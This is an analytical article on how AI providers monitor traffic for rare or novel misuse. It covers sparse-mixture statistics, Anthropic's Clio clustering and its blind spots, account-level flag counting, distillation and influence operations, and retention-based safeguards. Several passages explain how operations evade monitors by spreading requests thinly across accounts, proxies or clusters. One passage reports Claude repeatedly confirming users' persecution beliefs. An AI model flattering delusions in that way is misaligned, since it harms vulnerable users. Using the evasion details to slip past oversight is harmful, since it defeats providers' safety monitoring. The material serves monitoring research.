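The boundary applies when each cell's normal level is known. Donoho and Kipnis studied the case where only a reference sample of the same size as the new one is available. They use the fact that, if nothing has changed, each request in a cell is equally likely to come from either sample. If a cell contains 25 reference requests and 50 new ones, the chance of at least 50 of the 75 being new is about 0.3%. With a known normal level of 25, the chance of at least 50 new requests was seven in a million.

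In this setting, the boundary for r doubles, so the necessary shift grows by a factor of √2. The limit rises from 1.5 to about 2.1 standard deviations with 100 changed cells, and from 2.65 to about 3.75 with 10. A much larger reference sample restores the original limits. Simulations with 100,000 categories supported the theory, but Donoho and Kipnis counted a test as having power wherever it raised significantly more alarms with a change than without one, which is a much weaker standard than reliable detection.

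Baselines that change over time also cause false alarms. If each cell's level varied by a fifth from week to week, roughly 3,000 of the 100,000 cells would reach 40 requests, compared with about 340 if the levels were fixed. The excess measured by higher criticism would be more than 100 standard deviations, even if there were no new use.

Stoepker, Castro and colleagues developed a version of the test that doesn't need a known baseline (*Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams*, 2020). It repeatedly shuffles the observed values among all data streams to find how large the statistic gets by chance. The false positive rate is exact only if all normal values are independent and follow the same distribution in every stream and at all times. Cells differ in size and change with the season, so a provider would first have to predict each count and then apply the test to the prediction errors.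 Stoepker and colleagues did this with daily COVID-19 cases in Dutch municipalities. Any regular pattern the predictions miss, such as exam season, would look like a change.

### When requests and cells depend on one another

People often send several related requests in a row. If every user sends five requests to the same cell, a cell that averages 25 requests averages five users, and ten users bring its count to 50. Ten or more users appear by chance about 3% of the time, so checking 100,000 such cells once would produce about 3,200 false alarms, compared with 0.7 if requests were independent. A provider can avoid this by counting users instead of requests, though the counts will be smaller.

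Traffic in different cells also rises and falls together, for instance when schools close. The 2015 review reports that higher criticism can work poorly when scores are strongly correlated, although a modified version can exploit known correlations. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, derived alarm thresholds for dependent scores, a problem that had been largely unsolved. The result assumes that scores depend less on each other the further apart they are in a sequence. But cells in an embedding space have no natural sequence, and a school holiday can affect thousands of them.

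Even controlled AI data may not meet the theory's requirements. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) applies sparse-mixture theory to audits that check whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Only 4 of 12 combinations of model and text clearly passed the paper's strictest checks, which included a false positive rate close to the intended one.

### When cells are too small or too large

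A new use is harder to detect if it spreads over several cells or falls into a very large one, as the earlier calculations for one cell showed. For instance, spreading 25 requests evenly over ten cells that normally hold 25 each shifts each cell by only half a standard deviation, below the limit of 2.65.

When a change is split across related cells, merging those cells can make it detectable. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) considers scores that come in rows of k, where a change affects either a whole row or none of it. Higher criticism has no power below the usual boundary when applied to all the scores separately. Combining each row into one score first lowers the boundary for r by a factor of k.

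Suppose a new use adds eight requests to each of ten neighbouring cells, a shift of 1.6 standard deviations in each. Merging the ten cells gives one that normally holds 250 requests and now has 80 more, a shift of about five standard deviations. If merging all cells in groups of ten leaves 10,000 cells, the limit for finding one changed cell among them is about 4.3 standard deviations, so the new use is detectable in theory after merging.

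A monitor can test merged groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 cells as well as individual cells. This raises the number of tests only from 100,000 to 111,100, which hardly affects a Bonferroni threshold. Merging helps only if the groups bring together the ten cells that the new use changes. If those ten cells lie in ten different groups, merging dilutes the signal further.

The 2021 paper also describes a case in which nearly all scores shift very slightly and only a few shift more. Higher criticism can miss this change even though a test that sums the squared scores detects it. In AI traffic, such a broad change would more likely come from a popular new feature than from a rare use.

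### Uneven changes and several measurements per cell

Changed cells won't all change by the same amount. Cai and Wu extended the theory to almost any pair of score distributions, one for unchanged cells and one for changed cells. Whether detection is possible depends on how much more likely an extreme score is in a changed cell than in an unchanged one. Cai and Wu also proved that higher criticism remains optimal under fairly mild conditions.

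When the changed cells shift by different amounts, the largest shifts set the limit. Extra random variation in the changed cells also makes detection easier, because it gives some of them extreme scores. In the example with 10 changed cells, doubling the variance of their scores lowers the limit from 2.65 to about 1.8. A provider may therefore detect a use that grows quickly in a few cells even if most of the affected cells barely change.

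All of these results use one number per cell, but a provider could measure many things, such as the number of users, their languages, the age of their accounts and how worrying the requests are. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, points out that reducing several measurements to one score may discard useful information, and that researchers often choose the score ad hoc. So a boundary calculated from that score may not be the true limit. For example, a count alone would miss the earlier case in which questions about pump controllers become harmful but no more common.

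Kotekal extended Cai and Wu's results to data with many measurements and gave conditions under which a version of higher criticism is optimal. For each cell, this version calculates how much more likely its measurements are if the cell has changed than if it hasn't. It doesn't require the number of changed cells, but it generally requires the distribution of measurements in a changed cell, which a provider doesn't have for a use that nobody has anticipated.

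## Clustering millions of conversations: Anthropic's Clio

A monitor can find smaller changes when its cells keep conversations about the same use together, but ordinary conversation has no natural cells. In December 2024, Anthropic published a system that uses language models to create them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system groups conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude into thousands of clusters and names each one, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading what they wrote. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

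Anthropic designed Clio partly to find "unknown unknowns", uses and risks that nobody had anticipated. Unlike ProxyDrift, which sorts requests into a fixed list of labels, Clio derives its categories from the conversations, so a new use can get its own category if it is large and distinctive enough.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small language model extracts several *facets* from each one, such as its language or task. For the request facet, the model writes one or two English sentences describing what the user wanted, leaving out contact details and all proper nouns, including names.

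These summaries partly determine which uses Clio can separate. Because they are all in English, requests for the same thing in Hindi and Portuguese are likely to end up in the same cluster. But they also leave out proper nouns, so questions about one vulnerable model of pump controller are summarized as questions about industrial controllers in general, and a sudden interest in that model may be impossible to see. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries and found that 96% were accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though usually not the most harmful ones.

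Another model turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers, and Clio groups the embeddings with *k-means*. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. It tries to minimise

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where zᵢ is the embedding of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample, and it can reach many thousands. The exact values are secret, because they would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice as a separate cluster.

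To name a cluster, a stronger language model reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.

Since nobody can take in thousands of clusters at once, language models also arrange them in a hierarchy. Each level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor,

(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

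where n_top and n_base are the numbers of clusters at the top and bottom, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is one tenth, so the middle level has about 100. The instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which makes it less likely that a worrying cluster will disappear under a heading such as "writing help".

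Analysts browse the result as a tree or a map. They can colour the clusters by size, growth, language or safety score, and see how a cluster's make-up has changed over time. Authorised safety staff can also open individual conversations.

### A test with 20 large topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio's clusters reflect what people discuss by having Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics. A language model then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics, and 94% of the conversations were assigned the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

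Accuracy dropped to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the synthetic conversations worse. Some of the harmful topics overlapped.

The test is good evidence that Clio captures the overall mix of topics accurately. It provides almost no evidence about rare uses, because each of the 20 topics made up about 5% of the conversations. If Clio had also misplaced ten added conversations about a dangerous new use, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.05 percentage points. The last step of the test also relied on a list of the correct topics, which doesn't exist for a use that nobody has anticipated.

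Human reviewers checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. That error rate is low enough to describe a cluster of 100 conversations, but the three misplaced ones could be those a safety team wants to find. A more informative test would be to add groups of 10, 30 and 100 similar conversations to a million ordinary ones and record how often a cluster name described the added group. Anthropic could run this injection test.

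### Spam, role-play and resold access

Clio has found real misuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation revealed a coordinated operation. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Clio also flagged several high-traffic accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. Several of these operations used formats that would have evaded a simple search for matching text.

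The first two groups formed large clusters, and the third produced a lot of traffic. Automated accounts are easier for Clio to detect because they tend to generate many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues don't report the sizes of the clusters or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so the detection limit and false positive rate are unknown.

Anthropic also runs Clio when it thinks unexpected uses are likely. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer, and it ran Clio on conversations that used this ability. The results helped its safety team improve safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, the team examined clusters of political conversations. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works, but some led to further Clio runs, manual review and the removal of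 accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibited.

### Concern scores and missed flags

Clio can also check other safety systems. Anthropic already had classifiers that flagged harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). They compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

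The disagreements were more useful. Clusters with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms. The classifiers had often flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. They had also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Clusters with high scores but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing something. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

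By comparing clusters, a safety team can correct a whole class of errors at once, but this assumes the concern score is accurate. Human ratings and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations. Half of those conversations came from a set that Anthropic's systems had already flagged, so agreement on ordinary traffic could be lower.

Averages hide rare cases here too. If a share f of a cluster's conversations score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is

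1 + 4f

If one conversation in a cluster of 100 is extremely worrying and scores 5, while the rest score 1, the cluster's average is only 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with an average below 1.75 out of their chart to keep it readable, so this cluster would need 19 such conversations to appear. Using each cluster's highest score instead would reveal single cases. However, if the model wrongly gave a 5 to one harmless conversation in 1,000, nearly 2,900 of 30,000 clusters with 100 conversations each would contain at least one false alarm.

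### The price of 30 examples

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as "a single example of extreme misuse", and that it can't prove that a harmful use is absent. How rare a pattern can be before Clio misses it depends partly on the size of the sample.

They put the cost of a run with 100,000 conversations at $48.81, of which $45 pays for extracting facets. If a use has prevalence ε, a random sample of N conversations contains εN examples on average, and the probability that it contains none is

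(1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN)

If a use makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations, a run of 100,000 conversations contains one example on average, and 37% of such runs contain none. A run of three million contains 30 examples on average and costs about $1,460.

| Conversations in the run | Cost at 2024 prices | Expected examples at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of none | Expected examples at 1 in a million | Chance of none |
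|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $49 | 1 | 37% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 300,000 | $146 | 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 million | $488 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 | 37% |
| 3 million | $1,464 | 30 | Practically zero | 3 | 5% |

A run expected to contain 30 examples will usually contain between 20 and 41, because the number varies by chance. Anthropic's main study of general use in 2024 covered a million conversations, so it would have included about ten examples of a use this rare.

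At these prices, even a billion conversations would cost less than half a million dollars, although a provider would be unlikely to want to spend that every day. Getting the 30 examples into a cluster of their own is harder than covering the cost.

### Why k-means may bury them

Since the number of centres is fixed, k-means does best to give a small group its own centre only if no other position would reduce the total squared distance more. Imagine a cluster with N ordinary conversations and m from the new use, and let D be the distance between the averages of these two groups. Separating them reduces the total by

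mN/(m + N) × D²

The alternative is to use the extra centre to split another cluster of N ordinary conversations in half. If that cluster is roughly bell-shaped and has a standard deviation s along its longest direction, the split reduces the total by about 0.64Ns². (The 0.64 is 2/π.) Separating the new use is the better choice only if

D/s > √(0.64(m + N)/m)

The table shows how far 30 conversations have to be from their neighbours in a run of three million.

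| Ordinary conversations per cluster | Clusters in the run | Distance needed, D/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 14.6 |

The published cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations. At that size, 30 similar conversations have a fair chance of forming their own cluster, but reviewing all 30,000 clusters at one minute each would take 500 hours. Using fewer, larger clusters would shorten the review but make it more likely that the new use is grouped with other conversations and missed. The algorithm also doesn't always find the best grouping, because the result depends on where the cluster centres start.

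The name of a larger cluster probably won't reveal a small new use within it. If the 30 conversations are in a cluster with 1,000 others, the 50 summaries that the naming model reads will include one or two of them on average, and none about 22% of the time. The model is also instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries "rather than reflecting only one or two". Even in a cluster with only 100 others, the new use would make up less than a quarter of the summaries.

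Liu and colleagues found signs that cluster descriptions can be poor guides to individual conversations. They built a simplified version of Clio to compare with Urania, their system with formal privacy guarantees. A language model rated how well each system's descriptions summarised individual conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, and both systems averaged below 1.4. The simplified version used different models from Anthropic's, so Clio itself may do better.

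Density-based clustering might suit rare uses better. An algorithm such as HDBSCAN groups points that lie unusually close together and leaves isolated points unassigned. The number of clusters isn't fixed in advance, so 30 very similar conversations could form their own cluster in a very large sample. If the 30 conversations were more varied, the algorithm might leave them unassigned, along with many thousands of unrelated outliers.

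Tamkin and colleagues tried HDBSCAN for building the hierarchy but preferred the results of their language-model method. For the basic clusters, they found that k-means worked surprisingly well, because conversations form a continuum with few clear boundaries. That is a sensible reason to choose k-means for a general map of use, but they don't report which method is better at isolating a rare group.

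### Small clusters that Clio deletes

For general research, Clio removes small clusters to protect privacy. Each cluster must exceed a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of separate accounts. A language model also reads each cluster's description and removes any cluster that seems to contain private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak medical details from synthetic conversations despite its layers of filters, and argues that such systems need formal privacy guarantees.

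Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example minimum cluster size. With that minimum, Clio would delete the group of 30 even if k-means had separated it perfectly. A run would need about 6.2 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including 50 examples, and would cost roughly $3,000. A bigger sample wouldn't help if all the examples came from one person, because the cluster would still have too few accounts.

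In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the check for private information, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This removes a serious obstacle to finding rare misuse, but only for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups worked with aggregate results. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). Aggregate results are suitable for studying common uses, but outsiders can't use them to check whether Anthropic has missed a small one.

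Formal privacy guarantees can hide even more topics. With its weakest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. With the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%.

Between the weakest setting and the next one, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering algorithm systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Urania also describes clusters using only a set of about 200 keywords, so a new use could form a cluster whose description doesn't mention it.

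### Filtering before clustering

For its election work, Anthropic first had a small language model ask of each conversation whether it related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the 2024 election, "even if only loosely". Clio then clustered only those that did. If a filter passes a share a of the new use and a share b of everything else, the prevalence among the remaining conversations is

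εa / (εa + (1 − ε)b)

If a dangerous new use makes up 1 in 100,000 of three million conversations, it appears in 30 of them. A filter for conversations about industrial control systems that passes 90% of those 30 and 1 in 1,000 of the others would leave about 3,030 conversations, 27 of them from the new use. The prevalence of the use would rise to about 1 in 110.

Filtering mainly saves reviewers' time. With 100 conversations per cluster, a reviewer has about 30 clusters to examine instead of 30,000. With so few to examine, the safety team can also make the clusters smaller, which makes the new use more likely to stand out. Filtering doesn't save much computing, because the small model still has to read every conversation. That would cost roughly $850 at 2024 prices, compared with $1,460 for a full run.

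Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a study of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% (roughly 1,275) concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% (roughly five) violated Anthropic's election policies. An election filter that passed all the violations would raise their prevalence from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 255.

But five violations in the sample are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the reported figure to more than double it. Five conversations would also be unlikely to form a cluster, and they may have had little in common apart from breaking the same set of rules.

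A sample can focus on one kind of use without leaving out all the others. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers who read AI logs to oversample categories that are rare but critical. For example, a provider could include every conversation about industrial control systems and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate how common each use is, it would count each conversation sampled from the rest as 1,000.

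Filters may help find unexpected uses even though someone has to choose them, because a provider can often guess where an unexpected use would be dangerous without guessing what people will do. Anthropic's election filter specified a topic and its computer-use filter specified a new capability, but neither specified a kind of harm. Clio would still have to find uses outside the filtered areas in an unfiltered run.

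### Clustering by behaviour

In a later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations. A stronger model then rated the rest and described the problematic behaviour, and the researchers clustered those descriptions.

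The most common severe problem was potential distortion of the user's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations, including moderate cases, into 132 clusters averaging about 55 each. In one cluster, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude repeatedly confirmed this belief.

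Clustering by descriptions of behaviour grouped these conversations together, whereas clustering by request would probably have scattered them among topics such as family problems, work and technology. A provider can therefore make a use easier to separate by asking a different question about each conversation, even if it keeps the same embedding model and clustering algorithm.

The clusters also exposed mistakes in the ratings. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but some clusters contained users who did the reverse and made Claude call them "Master". Researchers could easily overlook a single misclassified conversation, but they can use a cluster of them to improve their definition.

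However, filtering can discard relevant conversations. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, so the rest never reached the clustering step. It also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which made sense for a study of harm to users but meant the study couldn't have discovered a new form of misuse. The study's rarest reported finding, users who acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, made up 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. This is still 18 times as common as a use that makes up 1 in 100,000.

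### Comparing clusters between periods

An analyst who colours Clio's map by growth can look for uses that are new or spreading. Running k-means separately on two months of conversations would produce two different sets of clusters, which could be difficult to match, especially the small ones. A provider can avoid this by clustering both months together and counting how many conversations in each cluster come from each month.

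A new use is much easier to detect if it gets its own cluster. Suppose a provider clusters two months of traffic together, with three million conversations from each month, and the new use accounts for 30 conversations, all in the second month. If those 30 form their own cluster, the probability that they would all fall in the second month by chance is about one in a billion. If they instead join a cluster that normally receives 100 conversations a month, its count rises to 130. Among 30,000 unchanged clusters of that size, about 70 would reach 130 by chance, even if the provider knew every cluster's normal level exactly.

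Sharma and colleagues measured change with fixed definitions instead of clusters, applying the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe problems became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Risky topics such as relationships made up a growing share of the conversations, but problems also became more common within those topics, so the change in topics couldn't fully explain the increase.

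The cause remains unclear. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but different people may also have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems. Ordinary traffic would have been a better source, but Anthropic keeps it for a shorter time.

Fixed definitions let a provider compare months, but only for patterns that someone has already described. Clusters can provide those descriptions. Once a cluster reveals a new use, the provider can use a SemSlicer-style question to find out when the use began and how quickly it has grown, as far back as the stored conversations go.

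## Misuse spread across many accounts, and the dispute over keeping the data

Clio exposed several groups of coordinated accounts because their conversations were similar. A provider can also group requests by account, time or shared infrastructure, such as a payment card or network address. A use that is rare across all traffic may then be common in one small group. Clio's topic filters raise prevalence in the same way, but they require someone to choose a topic.

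Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day from 50 million accounts, each of which sends 20. An operation controls 500 of the accounts and uses them for nothing else, so it sends 10,000 requests a day, or 1 in 100,000 of the total. All 500 connect through a proxy service, a relay that hides where traffic comes from, and 1,500 ordinary accounts use the same proxy. The 2,000 accounts send 40,000 requests a day, and a quarter of these belong to the operation. A reviewer who reads ten random requests from this group has a 94% chance of seeing at least one from the operation, compared with a 0.01% chance if the ten are drawn from all traffic.

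### Counting flags over a month

The provider still has to notice the proxy, and each request may look harmless by itself. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of the operation's. In one day, it flags about 500 of the operation's requests but also raises ten million false alarms, like the outlier detector in the earlier example. Counting each account's flags over a longer period works much better.

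| Period | Flags needed for an alarm | Operation's accounts found, out of 500 | Ordinary accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4 | 8 | 2,100 |
| One week | 10 | 82 | 88 |
| 30 days | 22 | 475 | 16 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that all ordinary accounts behave alike. But some people write crime novels or test computer security for a living. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary accounts also triggers the classifier 5% of the time, the monitor flags about 4,750 of these accounts over the month, and only one flagged account in eleven belongs to the operation. Grouping accounts by infrastructure solves this problem. The 1,500 ordinary accounts behind the proxy would probably include none of these unusual users, so 475 flagged accounts in a group of 2,000 would stand out.

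An operation can also spread its work more thinly. If it uses 5,000 accounts that each send two requests a day, each account averages three flags a month, fewer than the six for an ordinary account. Finding the operation then depends much more on what the accounts have in common.

### Thousands of accounts copying one model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic calls the practice illicit when a company distills another company's model covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

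Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. It also found that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers to train its models. A much smaller operation in Bangladesh used Claude to write false news stories in fixed batches.

| Operation | Accounts | Volume | Average per account |
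|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day | About 850 a day |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | 5 or 6 a day |
| False news in Bangladesh | 29 | At least 100 batches in total | 3 or 4 in total |

Anthropic doesn't give Claude's total traffic, but on a service with a billion requests a day, Alibaba's peak would be about 0.3% of traffic, and Moonshot's requests would be about 1 in 33,000. A hundred Bangladeshi batches would be 1 in 10 million requests, even if they all arrived on the same day. A limit of five or six requests a day per account might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but many ordinary users send more than that.

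To find distillation, Anthropic looks for irregular activity in metadata (information about requests and accounts, rather than the text). This points to accounts in proxy networks. Investigators then try to identify the organisation behind them so they can act against all its accounts at once. Anthropic also has classifiers that look for attempts to extract a model's abilities. Alibaba's requests would have been fairly easy to link by their text, because each contained the same added instruction. For the Bangladesh case, Anthropic reports only that its internal investigations found the activity.

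An operation can continue after its accounts are banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so accounts in the same network may have different owners.

Better checks on single requests would still have missed some misuse. One company used Claude to run thousands of invented personas on more than 20 dating apps and told users they were talking to real people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

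Accounts also don't always correspond to individual users. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group that was developing software for military drones, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so averaging a concern score over all nine would have made the group look less worrying. In another case, an account that appeared to have one user belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A political hacker rotated through stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model, so his traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners.

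### Only the operations that someone found

All of these operations were detected, so the cases can't show how many others went unnoticed. They probably over-represent operations that were large, repetitive or careless. Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Its separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber-related violations has the same limitation.

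Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the September report through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Such tips could help Anthropic estimate how many operations it misses. If outsiders reported ten operations and Anthropic had already found four of them, its detection rate would be about 40%. This estimate assumes that outsiders find a representative mix of operations and that Anthropic's chance of finding an operation doesn't depend on whether outsiders find it. Anthropic would also have to record tips about operations it already knew about, and the report contains no count of these.

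### Thirty days of conversations

Under *zero data retention*, a provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring organisations with this arrangement to accept 30-day retention in order to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

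Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A provider can't connect those tasks if it checks each request and immediately discards it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic expected its requirement to keep data to be unpopular and to threaten its business, but considered the requirement essential.

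The misuse report is good evidence that serious misuse spreads across accounts and sessions. It is much weaker evidence that the 30-day rule helps, because the rule covered only the newest models, and all but one of the cases involved other models.

One case shows how zero retention can hide misuse, though the first clue still came from a check on a single request. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for potentially dangerous virus research. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of researchers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

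Any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The monitor in the 30-day example would need only a running count of flags for each account, not stored conversations. But that count would include only signs that someone had already set a classifier to detect.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A monitor needs the text, or a fairly detailed summary of it, to connect the two. Stored text also lets a provider search old conversations for newly discovered patterns. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about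 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful applications.

### Moving the data to the customer

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both versions, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity.

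*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide for a system that stores some interactions with the customer. When a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling policy selects it, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, where it stays for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored copy. It began introducing the system in phases on September 22.

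This design may miss operations whose requests all look ordinary, unless the system retains other information about them. Suppose an operation sends 50 requests that no classifier refers. If the system samples 1% of interactions, it has a 9% chance of storing at least two of the 50, the minimum needed to connect any of them. With 10% sampling, the chance is 97%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sampling rate.

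OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one. The documentation also says that OpenAI can, as an exception, withdraw zero retention from specific customers for certain models. OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it.

Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Until it was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. By its own earlier argument, Anthropic was accepting a temporary gap in its ability to detect misuse across sessions.

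The public beta began in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system gives the customer's security team a "Safety Case" when it detects a possible threat. The file contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to check its own records to see what happened. Amazon and Google run the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, and the data stay within the cloud provider's environment.

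| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | The customer |

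Anthropic hasn't reported how many attacks it found through 30-day retention that checks on single requests had missed. Its September announcement doesn't give the length of the new system's rolling window. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a risk, but its announcement doesn't explain how the system would link accounts that belong to different customers.

### Why customers objected

Customers had good reasons to object to providers storing their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data with Anthropic would violate privacy rules. Anthropic heard similar concerns from the more than 100 customers that helped it develop the new system, many of which work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents,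 drug-safety reports or confidential financial information. When these customers add a company that stores their data, they may also have to notify all their own customers and change contracts.

The distillation cases show how much sensitive information conversations can contain. Requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude included internal company code and working passwords, and the people who sent them probably didn't know Anthropic would receive them. A provider that stores a month of conversations from many banks and hospitals would also be an attractive target for thieves.

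Customers may also judge some flags better than outside reviewers. A bank knows whether it hired someone to attack its network as a test, while an outside reviewer might see only an attack. But customers who review their own flags have to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

Technical measures can give customers stronger assurance than a promise that nobody will look at their data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses methods such as confidential computing, which protects data while a program processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a computer is running. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. Customers have to verify each new version of a monitor, and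 a provider may need to update it quickly when attackers change their methods.

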